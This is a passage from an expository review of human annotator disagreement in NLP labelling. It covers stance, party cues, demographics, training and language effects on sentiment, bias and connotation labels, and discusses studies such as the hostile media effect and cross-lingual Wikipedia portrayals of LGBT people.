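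Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated answers would help sort the texts. A text would count as subjective if people disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, and as ambiguous, difficult or poorly labelled if they disagreed with each other and changed their own answers. By this rule, 10% of the sentiment texts were subjective and 46% fell into the second group. But when two specialists sorted the same texts by reading them, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.11), and their categories did not explain how often annotators had agreed. The sources of disagreement are therefore easier to describe than to identify in a particular sentence.

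*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concludes that much of the variation in labels lies between individuals, most of whom have clear views. Its annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. That conclusion is compatible with the results on repeated answers, because a person can confidently choose one label today and another next month. For the same task, *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, proposes a second round of annotation to separate errors from labels with valid reasons behind them.

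Annotators also seem less consistent on a finer scale. In *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues had annotators rate Polish internet comments from 0 to 10 for qualities such as joy and negativity. The three annotators they examined closely often gave a different number when they rated the same comment again. Counting answers within one point of each other as a match raised their consistency by 55% on average. The annotators were also more likely to change a negativity rating if they saw the comment again on a different day, and more of their ratings then became milder.

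Majority voting makes labels more stable, which is a good reason to aggregate judgements. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 bilingual annotators judged whether 96 English and German texts were hateful, and judged them again at least two weeks later. Individuals repeated 74.5% of their answers on average, but the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts. However, the majority label matched the one from the texts' original annotators only 71.7% of the time, or 74.0% for the English texts. A group's majority label can therefore be stable even though another group would often choose a different one.

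### What training changes

Researchers can also try to prevent disagreement by training their annotators. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) compared trained annotators with crowdworkers on 1,700 sentences from US news. Both groups judged whether each sentence was biased, which is close to a connotation label but doesn't record whom the wording favours. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21 among the crowdworkers and 0.39 among the eight trained annotators.

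The trained annotators were master's students with high grades. They followed detailed instructions, which they helped to refine, and discussed their labels as a group weekly for the first three weeks. They had to hand in their labels before each discussion so that they couldn't influence each other. Afterwards, they had to explain their decisions. The researchers kept only labels that an annotator could justify, and discarded all of one annotator's work for this reason.

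Spinde and colleagues conclude that the trained annotators, who were students, produced better labels. The students probably did avoid some mistakes, because their training taught them to distinguish biased wording from language that is merely polarising. A crowdworker with brief instructions could easily confuse the two. The researchers also told the students to work carefully instead of quickly.

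But the training also seems to have changed the annotators' standard, probably by making them require stronger evidence before they called a sentence biased. Majorities of the trained annotators called 43.9% of the sentences biased, compared with 59.9% for the crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers had only made random slips, equally often in both directions, correcting those slips should have raised the figure further above 50%, but it fell well below 50%.

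The better standard depends on what "biased" is meant to measure. The trained annotators are the better judges of bias as the instructions define it, but a crowd that resembles newspaper readers may be a better guide to what those readers would notice, even with a lower alpha. A researcher could test what training does by giving a second group different but equally reasonable instructions. If that group's alpha also rose but its labels moved in another direction, training would be teaching people a shared rule more than helping them find the right answer.

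*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) distinguishes between instructions that encourage annotators to express their own beliefs and instructions that make everyone apply one belief. The second kind can still be useful because it can produce consistent labels, but researchers should describe those labels as applications of a shared rule. High agreement among annotators doesn't show that untrained readers would agree with the rule.

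### Majority votes, averages and exclusions

Suppose ten annotators label two sentences about a mayor. All ten call "The mayor chairs the transport committee" neutral. Five call "The mayor refused to back down over the bus lanes" positive because they think she kept a promise, and five call it negative because they think she ignored objections. If positive counts as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, both sentences average 0. A study that averages labels will record both as neutral, although no annotator called the second sentence neutral.

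Öhman and Mohammad describe a similar problem in a collection of tweets that uses a single value for both neutral and mixed tweets. Among tweets that annotators had marked with both positive and negative emotions, 38.2% had this value, compared with 16.4% of the others. A researcher who sees only the value can't tell whether a tweet expressed little feeling or conflicting feelings.

Different rules can also give the same votes different labels. The table below compares a majority vote, an average and a rule that keeps a sentence only if at least eight of ten annotators agree. The average uses the cut-offs that Field and colleagues adopted from Rashkin and colleagues, where scores from −0.25 to +0.25 are neutral.

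| Positive / neutral / negative votes | Majority vote | Average | Label from the average | At least eight must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 0 | neutral | 0.0 | neutral | neutral |
| 5 / 0 / 5 | no majority | 0.0 | neutral | excluded |
| 4 / 0 / 6 | negative | −0.2 | neutral | excluded |
| 0 / 6 / 4 | neutral | −0.4 | negative | excluded |

With six negative and four positive votes, the majority label is negative but the average gives neutral. With six neutral and four negative votes, the majority label is neutral but the average gives negative. All three rules are common enough that a researcher could use any of them without having to justify the choice.

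Whether a sentence gets a label also depends on the number of annotators. Spinde and colleagues had eight annotators judge each sentence, and marked the 9.05% of sentences without a majority "no agreement". In a larger set of 3,700 sentences, they used five annotators and two labels, which made ties impossible, so no sentence was marked "no agreement". Alpha was almost the same, at 0.40, which suggests that the annotators agreed no more than before.

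Some researchers exclude the cases on which annotators differ most. In a separate task, Field and colleagues had two annotators read news articles about the #MeToo movement and rank the people and institutions in them from 1 to 7 by how powerful they were. One annotator consistently ranked institutions such as the New York Times high, while the other ranked them low. The researchers dropped every case where the ranks differed by more than two points and averaged the rest. Because the difference was consistent, it seems to reflect different ideas of what it means for an institution to be powerful and is unlikely to be carelessness. Readers can't see this from the averages once the clearest cases are gone.

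Excluding whole annotators can have a larger effect. Suppose seven of ten annotators consistently read some sentences one way and the other three consistently read them another way. Two annotators picked at random will agree 53% of the time. If a researcher removes the three as unreliable, agreement rises to 100%, and nobody who sees the finished dataset will know that three of the ten read the sentences differently.

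Questions with an obvious answer are a fairer test of carelessness than disagreement with the majority. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran used such questions to remove six of their 28 annotators, and found that agreement was comparable with or without those six. Repeating some questions also helps, because someone who disagrees with the majority but gives the same answers two weeks later is probably not clicking at random.

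In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends that researchers analyse patterns of disagreement as well as report a coefficient. With the ten annotators, they could check whether the three who disagreed with the rest support the same party or read the same newspaper. They can do this only if they have kept each person's answers and asked the annotators about themselves.

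## How a reader's stance changes the label

If three of ten annotators keep disagreeing with the rest, and all three support the same party, their politics may be affecting their labels. The best-known evidence for such an effect is *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, for which Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and much of the coverage concerned how far Israel was to blame.

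Before watching the programmes, 68 students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. Afterwards, they rated the programmes from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel), with 5 as fair. They also estimated the percentages of favourable and unfavourable references to Israel, and predicted how many neutral viewers would come to see Israel more negatively. The table shows their average answers.

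| Students | Bias rating | Favourable references | Unfavourable references | Neutral viewers expected to turn more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Israeli | 2.9 | 16% | 57% | 68% |
| Neutral or mixed | 3.8 | 19% | 54% | 65% |
| Pro-Arab | 6.7 | 42% | 26% | 37% |

The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought that the coverage favoured the other side, a pattern now called the hostile media effect. Their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references are close to the labels that a bias study collects. With the usual coding, the average label for Israel is −0.41 among the pro-Israeli students and +0.16 among the pro-Arab students. A bias study would therefore have found the networks hostile to Israel if all its annotators were pro-Israeli, and mildly favourable to Israel if they were all pro-Arab.

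Asking how "most people" would react, as Sheng and colleagues did, may still produce answers that depend on the respondent's own stance. When the two partisan groups predicted how neutral viewers would react, their predictions differed by 31 percentage points. Wishful thinking can't explain this gap, because partisans would presumably prefer to believe that neutral viewers will side with them.

### Different standards and different perceptions

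Vallone and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have judged the same content by different standards. Someone convinced that the evidence strongly favours one side will find a balanced report unfair, because it makes the other side look better than it deserves. Partisans on opposite sides can then agree about what a programme said and still both complain about it. Alternatively, the students may have perceived or remembered different content, perhaps because people pay more attention to attacks on their own side.

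Different perceptions and different standards both seem to be part of the explanation. The two sides gave different estimates of favourable and unfavourable references, which suggests that they perceived the content differently. But they still disagreed about whether it was biased when the researchers adjusted for how favourable each student thought it was, so their standards must have differed too.

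Asking annotators about a sentence's connotation should give labels that depend less on their stance than asking whether it is biased, as long as they keep the two apart. For example, "The auditor found that the mayor had broken spending rules" is negative about the mayor, and her supporters and opponents can agree on that even if only her supporters find the sentence unfair. If annotators have to judge bias, as in the news study by Spinde and colleagues, their answers will also depend on what they think the mayor deserves.

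The experiment probably overstates the effect of stance on labels for single sentences. The students had to recall 36 minutes of television, while an annotator can reread the sentence. The researchers also recruited members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations within six weeks of the events, when feelings were strong.

In earlier pilot studies, supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rated specific articles after the 1980 US election, and Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these participants felt strongly about either candidate. Three days before the election, the researchers had telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate.

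Researchers can't easily solve the problem by choosing neutral or well-informed annotators. On every measure, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. But only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict thought the coverage was biased against Israel. Better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between those of the two sides, so the neutral students' answers don't clearly show that the pro-Arab students misperceived the coverage. Among partisans, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side (correlations of 0.31 for pro-Israeli and 0.41 for pro-Arab students). They also tended to care more about the conflict, so it is hard to separate the effect of knowledge from that of involvement.

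### Party names and other cues

An annotator's beliefs about a party can change a label even if the annotator neither likes nor dislikes the party. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had ten annotators each label 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. Each statement carried a randomly assigned party name or no name. Annotators were more likely to label a statement as pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect, perhaps because people associate these parties less strongly with one position on immigration.

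According to the paper's abstract, annotators were less likely to label a statement as anti-immigration when it carried the name of the populist radical right party. A later paper on annotation bias describes the study as finding the opposite, which would better fit what people expect of such a party.

The results also suggest that annotators used party names mainly to interpret ambiguous statements. "Immigration policy must change" probably means something different from the Greens than from the radical right, so using the names is sensible if a researcher wants to know what a party stands for. But it is a problem if the researcher wants to know whether the wording of the manifestos differs. Annotators who expect the Greens to favour immigration will label the party's ambiguous sentences as favourable, and the study will then report their expectations as a difference between the texts.

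#### Clear and vague statements

In the later paper, *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and another 2,000 in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for the Dutch experiment, and later repeated it in the US with adapted sentences.

Participants read statements attributed to a political party on four issues and said whether the party was in favour, was against or had expressed no stance. Some read clear statements, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". Others read vague ones, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", which, strictly speaking, states no position on immigration policy. For some participants, the researchers replaced the party's name with "X".

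Nearly everyone labelled the clear statements correctly. By the strict definition, the correct answer for the vague statements was "no stance", but most participants inferred a position anyway, usually a negative one. Vagueness lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when participants could see the party's name and by 30 points when they couldn't. Hiding the name therefore reduced the effect of vagueness by about a third. The remaining errors must have another cause, such as a belief that people who mention the number of immigrants usually want fewer of them.

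The comparison of named and hidden parties was not part of the original plan, and it combines all four issues. An analysis by issue suggests that hiding the party didn't reduce the influence of prior beliefs on immigration. Hiding names may therefore work on average but not for the topic a researcher is studying. Names can also be hard to hide, since most American readers would still recognize Donald Trump in a sentence about "X" and his border wall.

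#### Information about the author

Researchers often show annotators more than a single sentence, and the context they choose can also change the labels. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) collected 562 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election and asked crowdworkers whether each writer supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. They showed each tweet in six versions. One had no added context, and the others added either part of the writer's profile, the full profile, two earlier tweets, two earlier political tweets or the writer's party registration. At least three people labelled each version.

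On average, 84% of the labels for tweets without context matched the majority label. This rose to 88% when annotators saw earlier political tweets or the writer's party. But the majority labels from all six versions matched for only 43% of the tweets. Annotators who saw the same context often agreed on a label that annotators with a different context rejected.

Joseph and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate how often each annotator and each context produces errors. It estimates these error rates from provisional labels, uses the rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. According to the model, even a perfect annotator who saw no context would label about 35% of Trump supporters as neutral. Annotators who saw the writer's party too often inferred support for a candidate when the writer's position was unclear. The researchers read 90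 tweets whose labels had differed between contexts, and concluded that annotators who saw the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

Showing annotators the writer's party therefore raised agreement partly by giving them the same assumption. This is a particular problem for a study of connotation, because a writer's party is evidence of which candidate she supports but doesn't change what her words suggest about either candidate. An annotator who sees "Republican" above a tweet may read praise for Clinton as sarcastic when he would otherwise have taken it as sincere.

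The model also used the conflicting labels. A classifier trained on its estimates reached an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority labels. The researchers tested the classifiers on other users, whom they had labeled after reading all the available information about them. Like majority voting, this approach works only when there is a correct label to recover, such as which candidate a person supports.

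### Annotators' own politics

Van der Velden and colleagues also measured how far each participant was from the party in question on an eleven-point left-right scale. Participants far from a party were essentially no more likely to mislabel its statements. In the Netherlands, one additional point of distance changed the chance of a correct label by only 0.2 percentage points. Participants' votes and their agreement with the party on the issue made no difference either.

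Ideological distance had small, inconsistent effects for the vague statements. By the strict definition, Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 percentage points more likely to be correct than those close to it. By a looser definition that accepted some inferred positions, American participants far from the party were about 5 points less likely to be correct. The paper's results and conclusion differ on which country supports the researchers' hypothesis. An effect that changes direction with the country and the definition is weak evidence of a general ideological bias. Political knowledge, which the paper treats as more important, also had different effects in the two countries.

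This is good evidence that people with different politics can recognise a party's position about equally well, but weaker evidence about connotation, because participants didn't have to evaluate anything. A Republican voter and someone who despises the party can agree that it wants less immigration, but they may still disagree about whether "The senator stood firm on immigration" makes the senator look good.

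#### Judging the author's ideology

Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, found that annotators' politics had more influence in a study of Reddit posts. They paired posts that mentioned the same politician, organisation, place or ideology and asked American crowdworkers which one a left-leaning or right-leaning person was more likely to have written. After removing people who failed too many easy questions, they had 158 annotators and 630 pairs, with up to five answers per pair.

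Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators gave different majority answers more often than any other two groups in the study, which also compared people by how often they read political news and used Reddit. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because it should have made the centrists' majority answers vary the most. There were only 26 centrists, compared with 89 annotators on the left and 43 on the right.

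But politics explains only part of the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 for all annotators, 0.43 on the left, 0.37 on the right and 0.33 among centrists. Two people with the same politics therefore disagreed almost as often as two chosen from the whole group. If the left and the right each had a shared way of reading the posts, agreement within each group should have been much higher.

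Left- and right-leaning annotators differed most on prominent names strongly tied to one party, such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Party. Annotators were also less likely to attribute openly abusive posts about an opponent to someone on their own side. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than left-leaning ones to attribute a post abusing Biden to a right-leaning author. Shen and Rosé suggest that annotators may have wanted to avoid making their own side look bad.

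In these cases, readers disagreed despite the explicit wording because the question was about the author. Both sides could presumably see that the post was negative about Biden, so a question about him would probably have divided them less.

#### Slant in language model answers

Readers with opposing political views can see bias in the same direction. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans compare anonymous answers from language models and rate their political slant. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted towards Democratic views. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

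If the hostile media effect had dominated, Democrats would have seen a slant towards the Republicans. Most people probably care less about a chatbot's answer than the students in 1982 cared about the massacre, and the raters compared answers side by side instead of recalling a long programme. The answers may also have leaned clearly enough for both sides to notice. They could still have been accurate, since a true statement can sound partisan when one party repeats it more often.

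Readers who agree on the direction of a slant can also disagree about its size. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, perceived slant fell significantly, and it fell more among Republicans. Similarly, all groups of annotators in a bias study might agree that a newspaper favours one party, but the size of the bias score would still depend on how many annotators came from each group.

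#### Sentences most open to stance

A reader's stance seems most likely to change the label when a sentence describes an act without clearly evaluating it, especially if the sentence is about a well-known partisan figure. The earlier sentence about the mayor who refused to back down over the bus lanes is an example, while "The mayor is a crook" leaves much less room for a different label. Annotators also have more reason to rely on a name or party when the sentence is vague, but if the official is unknown, they have little to go on except the wording.

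A reader's stance may change connotation labels mainly when a sentence is vague, but this is inferred from experiments that asked different questions. Van der Velden and colleagues varied how explicit the sentences were but asked about party positions, while Shen and Rosé asked about authors. A direct test would show supporters and opponents of the same politician clear and vague sentences about that person, ask only for connotation labels, and check whether the two groups' labels differ mainly on the vague sentences.

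### Attitudes and demographic groups

Researchers who want to check for such differences need information about their annotators, which they often don't have. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) emailed the researchers who wrote 23 dataset papers. Sixteen replied, and most had not collected demographic information or considered doing so. When researchers do collect it, they often ask about gender and age, but not about attitudes to the people or topics in the texts.

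#### Gender and sentiment

Biester and colleagues found four datasets that recorded annotators' gender. Two concerned the emotions and sentiment in texts, one the similarity of words, and one whether a writer was committed to the truth of a statement. They compared the distribution of men's and women's labels, then reassigned the annotators to two groups at random up to 10,000 times to see how often chance produced an equally large difference. They also tested whether annotators agreed more with others of their own gender. They found almost no significant differences.

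The exception was the sentiment dataset, in which 736 men and 744 women labelled 14,071 texts on a five-point scale. Men chose the intermediate labels "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. This difference would not show up in many bias studies, because researchers who reduce the scale to positive, neutral and negative combine "somewhat positive" with "very positive".

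The sentiment result deserves the most weight because so many people took part. The dataset on emotions in headlines had only three men and three women. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the test could detect little except a very consistent difference. But the sentiment texts were about age and ageing, and men and women may have similar attitudes to that topic and still differ on another. Biester and colleagues warn against applying their results to every task or group.

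#### Evidence from toxicity labels

Studies of toxic language have found clearer differences between demographic groups. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) analysed English Wikipedia comments, each judged toxic or not by about ten people. Among comments labelled by both groups in each comparison, women labelled 16.4% as toxic and men 12.1%. Native speakers of English labelled 16.9% as toxic and other people 11.8%, while people over 30 labelled 15.1% as toxic and younger people 12.5%.

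People without a bachelor's degree also labelled more comments as toxic than people with one (15.2% and 12.6%). But education had no significant effect once the researchers analysed individual annotators and controlled for the other characteristics. The raw gap may come from something else that differs between the groups, such as language. Education would have looked about as important as age from the percentages alone.

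These results show that different groups can apply the same label to the same texts at different rates, and this carries over to connotation. The size and direction of the differences probably don't. A toxicity label mostly depends on how severe a comment has to be before an annotator objects to it. Some comments also insult a group the annotator belongs to, which is a different experience from reading that a mayor dodged an interview. And a person's attitude to the mayor can move a connotation label from positive to negative, while toxicity labels have no positive side.

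#### How much groups explain

A difference between group averages can be real even if groups explain little of the disagreement about a particular text. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, examined this in four datasets of labels for toxicity and hate speech. They call a comment's labels polarized when the labels form two separate peaks, for example if half the annotators choose 1 out of 5 and the other half choose 5. If gender explains the polarization, this two-peak pattern should disappear when researchers look at men's and women's labels separately.

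In the two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment, one of them from a 2022 study of annotators' beliefs and identities by Sap and colleagues, some comments remained polarized however Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos divided the annotators. In the two datasets with 70 or more annotators per item, they could always find a group that was not polarized, but this is limited evidence because a few people out of 70 will nearly always agree. They attribute the unexplained polarization in the smaller panels to a lack of annotators, and estimate that about 20 per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis.

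They then tested whether real groups were more or less polarized internally than random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gender and ethnicity had statistically significant effects in several of the datasets, and the researchers conclude that both are consistent causes of polarization. Most of the effects were small, such as 0.03 for men and −0.03 for women in one of the large datasets. They were larger in the data from Sap and colleagues, at 0.09 for men and −0.24 for women. The paper's formula and its explanation contradict each other on what positive and negative values mean, so the size of these figures is more reliable than their sign.

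People who said that toxic comments are never a problem had one of the highest values, 0.30, compared with 0.21 for African American annotators in the same dataset. The 0.30 figure comes from a small amount of data, but it makes sense that people's opinions about toxic comments would affect how they label them.

#### A direct comparison from images

The best comparison of attitudes and demographic groups comes from a study of images, not text. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) analysed about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. The images were about immigration, guns, abortion, LGBTQ+ rights and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Participants rated images on a seven-point scale and answered questions about their politics and background.

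Sirotkina checked whether the gap between two groups was stable by randomly splitting each group in half and calculating the gap for every image in each half. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.74 for Democrats and Republicans, but only 0.20 for men and women and 0.27 for younger and older people. If Democrats liked an image more than Republicans did in one half of the sample, they usually did in the other half too, whereas the gender and age gaps were mostly noise.

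The age comparison had few raters, perhaps only seven to ten people in each age group per image. Small numbers are a less convincing explanation for gender, because each image probably had about as many male and female raters as Democratic and Republican ones. More likely, men and women differed little on most images. The direction of the gender gap also depended on the topic. Women rated 76% of the gun images higher than men did, while men rated 78% of the LGBTQ+ images higher than women did, so an average over all topics would hide much of the difference.

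Sirotkina also trained classifiers to predict from an image which groups would disagree about it. Accuracy on whichever outcome was harder to predict, where guessing gives about 50%, was 78.9% for liberals and conservatives, 78.5% for people with warmer feelings towards one party or the other, and 68.7% for Democrats and Republicans. It was between 50% and 58% for every demographic comparison. A more elaborate model that also learned from individual ratings raised this to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education. Demographic differences therefore exist, but researchers need more data and a better model to find them.

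Party differences also remained among people of the same gender. Accuracy was 82.0% for Democratic and Republican women. If party mainly stood in for gender, there should have been little difference left to predict.

An image can produce a strong reaction without any wording, and the researchers chose subjects on which the American parties are known to disagree. The advantage of attitudes over demographic groups may therefore be smaller for sentences, particularly those about local or little-known people, and in countries where party loyalties are weaker. But the result fits the evidence from text, where left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differed on partisan names and gender made almost no difference to sentiment labels.

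Attitudes probably predict connotation labels better than demographic categories do, at least for political topics. Balancing annotators by age and gender won't necessarily balance their politics, and a classifier trained on labels from a politically one-sided group may reproduce that group's readings. In a study of news about a mayor, asking annotators whether they voted for her would probably be more useful than asking their age.

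## How culture and language change the label

Some bias studies compare how newspapers or encyclopedias describe the same people in different languages. Their annotators usually live in different countries, so any difference in the labels may come from the annotators as well as the texts.

*Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2020) compares the English, Spanish and Russian articles on the mathematician Alan Turing, who had hormone injections after the British authorities prosecuted him for being gay in 1952. In the English article he "accepted" the injections, in the Spanish one he "chose" them (*escogió*), and in the Russian one he "preferred" them (*предпочёл*). "Accepted" suggests Turing had little control, while the other two verbs make the injections sound like his own decision. "Preferred" can even suggest they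 were a good thing.

But these are impressions of the English translations. If Russian biographers routinely use *предпочёл* for any choice between two options, Russian readers may not take it to mean that Turing liked the injections.

### Labels in three languages

Park and colleagues collected connotation frames in English, Russian and Spanish. For each language, they took 300 common verbs from news articles and three typical contexts for each verb, which gave 900 phrases such as "the firefighter rescued the boy". Three annotators judged each phrase. The annotators for English lived in the United States, those for Russian in Russia, and those for Spanish in nine South American countries.

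The annotators judged whether the subject had more power than the object, how much agency (control over events) the subject had, and how the writer felt about the subject and the object. Even these questions were hard to translate. The translators found no single Russian word for "agency" and had to use a combination of words.

The average alpha was 0.22 for English, 0.26 for Spanish and 0.31 for Russian. Park and colleagues argue that very high agreement would have been a sign that the task was oversimplified. Opposite labels were rare, since most disagreements were between neutral and another label. If only opposite labels count as disagreement, pairs of annotators agreed 92.5% of the time. Like the lenient figures from Rashkin and colleagues, this percentage isn't corrected for chance.

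The alphas also exclude some of the original annotators. Park and colleagues discarded the work of the 14.4% of workers who most often disagreed with the other two people judging the same phrase, suspecting that they had paid less attention to the instructions. Some probably had, but all workers had to keep answering at least 70% of the built-in quiz questions correctly, so the discarded workers had already passed one test of attention. Their disagreement alone could not distinguish careful annotators with unusual readings from careless ones.

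The researchers averaged the remaining answers on a scale from −1 to +1 and labeled any average between −0.35 and +0.35 as neutral. One positive and two neutral answers average 0.33, as do two positive answers and one negative answer, so both sets are labeled neutral.

Discarding a worker's answers can also change a label under this rule. Park and colleagues kept phrases with only two answers left. If a phrase had one positive and two neutral answers, discarding a neutral one would raise the average to 0.50 and make the label positive.

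### Reusing English labels

Labels are expensive to collect, so researchers would like to reuse English ones for other languages. Park and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first gave each verb a single label by averaging over its contexts. They then translated the Russian and Spanish verbs into English and checked whether the English verb had the same label. Native speakers removed doubtful translations, which left 125 Russian and 135 Spanish verbs to compare. Power labels differed for 37.6% of the Russian verbs and 51.1% of the Spanish ones. Labels for the writer's attitude to the subject differed for 21.6% and 34.8%, and labels for the writer's attitude to the object differed for 30.4% and 37.0%.

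Some of these differences would arise without translation, because even within one language a verb's average label often fails to match its label in a particular phrase. For the writer's attitude to the subject, the two labels differed 18.4% of the time in Russian and 29.6% in Spanish. Park and colleagues use these figures as a baseline. Translation adds 3 to 5 percentage points to the baseline for attitude to the subject and about 7 for attitude to the object, but 13 points for power in Russian and 24 in Spanish. Positive and negative connotations therefore seem to change less in translation than connotations of power do.

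The baseline is imperfect because, within one language, the verb's average includes the answers about the phrase, whereas the translated labels come from different people. A better baseline would come from a second group of Americans labelling the same English phrases. With an alpha of 0.22, their labels would probably often differ from the first group's too.

Park and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from one language and tested them on another. The table shows the average F1 scores.

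| Test language | Training language | Power | Attitude to subject | Attitude to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.411 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| English | Spanish | 0.295 | 0.381 | 0.434 |
| English | Russian | 0.401 | 0.411 | 0.443 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
| Spanish | English | 0.245 | 0.389 | 0.366 |
| Spanish | Russian | 0.340 | 0.390 | 0.422 |
| Russian | Russian | 0.453 | 0.464 | 0.549 |
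| Russian | English | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.492 |
| Russian | Spanish | 0.382 | 0.372 | 0.493 |

Classifiers usually did worse on a language they had not been trained on. The largest loss was for power in Spanish, where the score fell from 0.436 to 0.245 when the training labels were English. English was a partial exception, because a classifier trained on Russian labels did almost as well on English phrases as one trained on English labels.

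Some of the loss probably comes from the software rather than from connotation. When the researchers translated the Spanish test sentences into English before applying the English classifier, its score for power was 0.317, still low but better than 0.245. The languages also have something in common, because adding labels from a second language to the training data often helped. For example, adding Spanish labels raised the Russian score for attitude to the object from 0.549 to 0.592.

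### Biographies of LGBT people

Park and colleagues used their best classifiers to compare Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people who have articles in English, Russian and Spanish. They matched each person with a non-LGBT person in similar Wikipedia categories. Tim Cook's match was Steve Jobs, and Plato's was Aristotle.

These matched controls are necessary because power scores may differ between languages for everyone. Suppose LGBT people have an average power score of 0.30 in English and 0.10 in Russian. If their controls also average 0.30 and 0.10, the gap has nothing to do with sexual orientation. Russian verbs may have weaker connotations of power, or Russian annotators may be less likely to see power in a verb. But if the Russian controls average 0.20, the Russian articles seem to portray LGBT people as less powerful than similar people.

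LGBT people had significantly higher scores than their controls for sentiment, power and agency in English, and significantly lower scores for all three in Russian. In Spanish, all three scores were lower, but only the difference in agency was significant. Park and colleagues note that this resembles survey results on the acceptance of LGBT people, in which the United States scores 7.2 and Russia 3.4. The Spanish result fits this pattern less well, since Spain scores 8.1 and many editors of Spanish Wikipedia have been from Spain. However, the Spanish-language annotators all lived in South America.

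The researchers also read some of the articles with the largest gaps in power. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones reports that he received threats and that two attackers tried to kill him after he said on television that he was HIV-positive. The English article mentions his HIV status but not the threats or the attack. In this case, the classifier detected a difference in which facts the editors included, and the wording of the two articles may not differ in connotation. A later study compared the same biographies fact by fact.

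A classifier scored the Russian article on the novelist Hugh Walpole as negative for power and agency because it describes Somerset Maugham's unflattering portrait of him. The English article describes the portrait too, but the classifier skipped that sentence because its subject is Walpole's reputation, not Walpole. Differences in grammar can therefore be mistaken for differences in portrayal.

Park and colleagues advise against drawing "blackbox inferences" from the model and recommend using it to find articles for people to read. This is sensible given the F1 scores. The controls remove errors that affect both groups equally, but not errors that are more common in articles about LGBT people, for example because the classifier is less accurate on descriptions of discrimination.

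### Texts, words and annotators

A gap between languages has three possible explanations. The texts may differ, as with the attack on Jones. The words may have different connotations, as *предпочёл* and "preferred" perhaps do. Or the annotators may differ, for instance if people in one country are quicker to call any sentence negative.

Park and colleagues' labels don't show whether a difference comes from the words or the annotators, because only people in Russia judged the Russian phrases and only people in the United States judged the English ones. The phrases also differed. The Wikipedia comparison is better evidence that the texts differ, since the controls should remove general differences between words and between annotators.

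Researchers can isolate the effect of the annotators by showing the same text to people in different countries. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) used this method. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether 1,580 English posts were hateful, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. The five labels matched for only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

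Majority labels from any two groups of five people will sometimes differ, so Lee and colleagues also formed random groups that mixed the countries. The average agreement between countries was 78.8%, 2.58 standard deviations below the average for the random groups. Nationality therefore seems to affect labels beyond ordinary differences between individuals.

But even this design doesn't fully separate differences between annotators from differences in what words mean, because English words can have different connotations in different countries. Some of the posts contained local slurs that readers elsewhere may not know. The researchers also recruited annotators through different companies. Only the Singapore labels came from a service called Tictag, and they tended to differ most from the others. Some of that difference could come from the kind of people who work for Tictag. As with toxicity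 labels, the size of the differences may not carry over to connotation.

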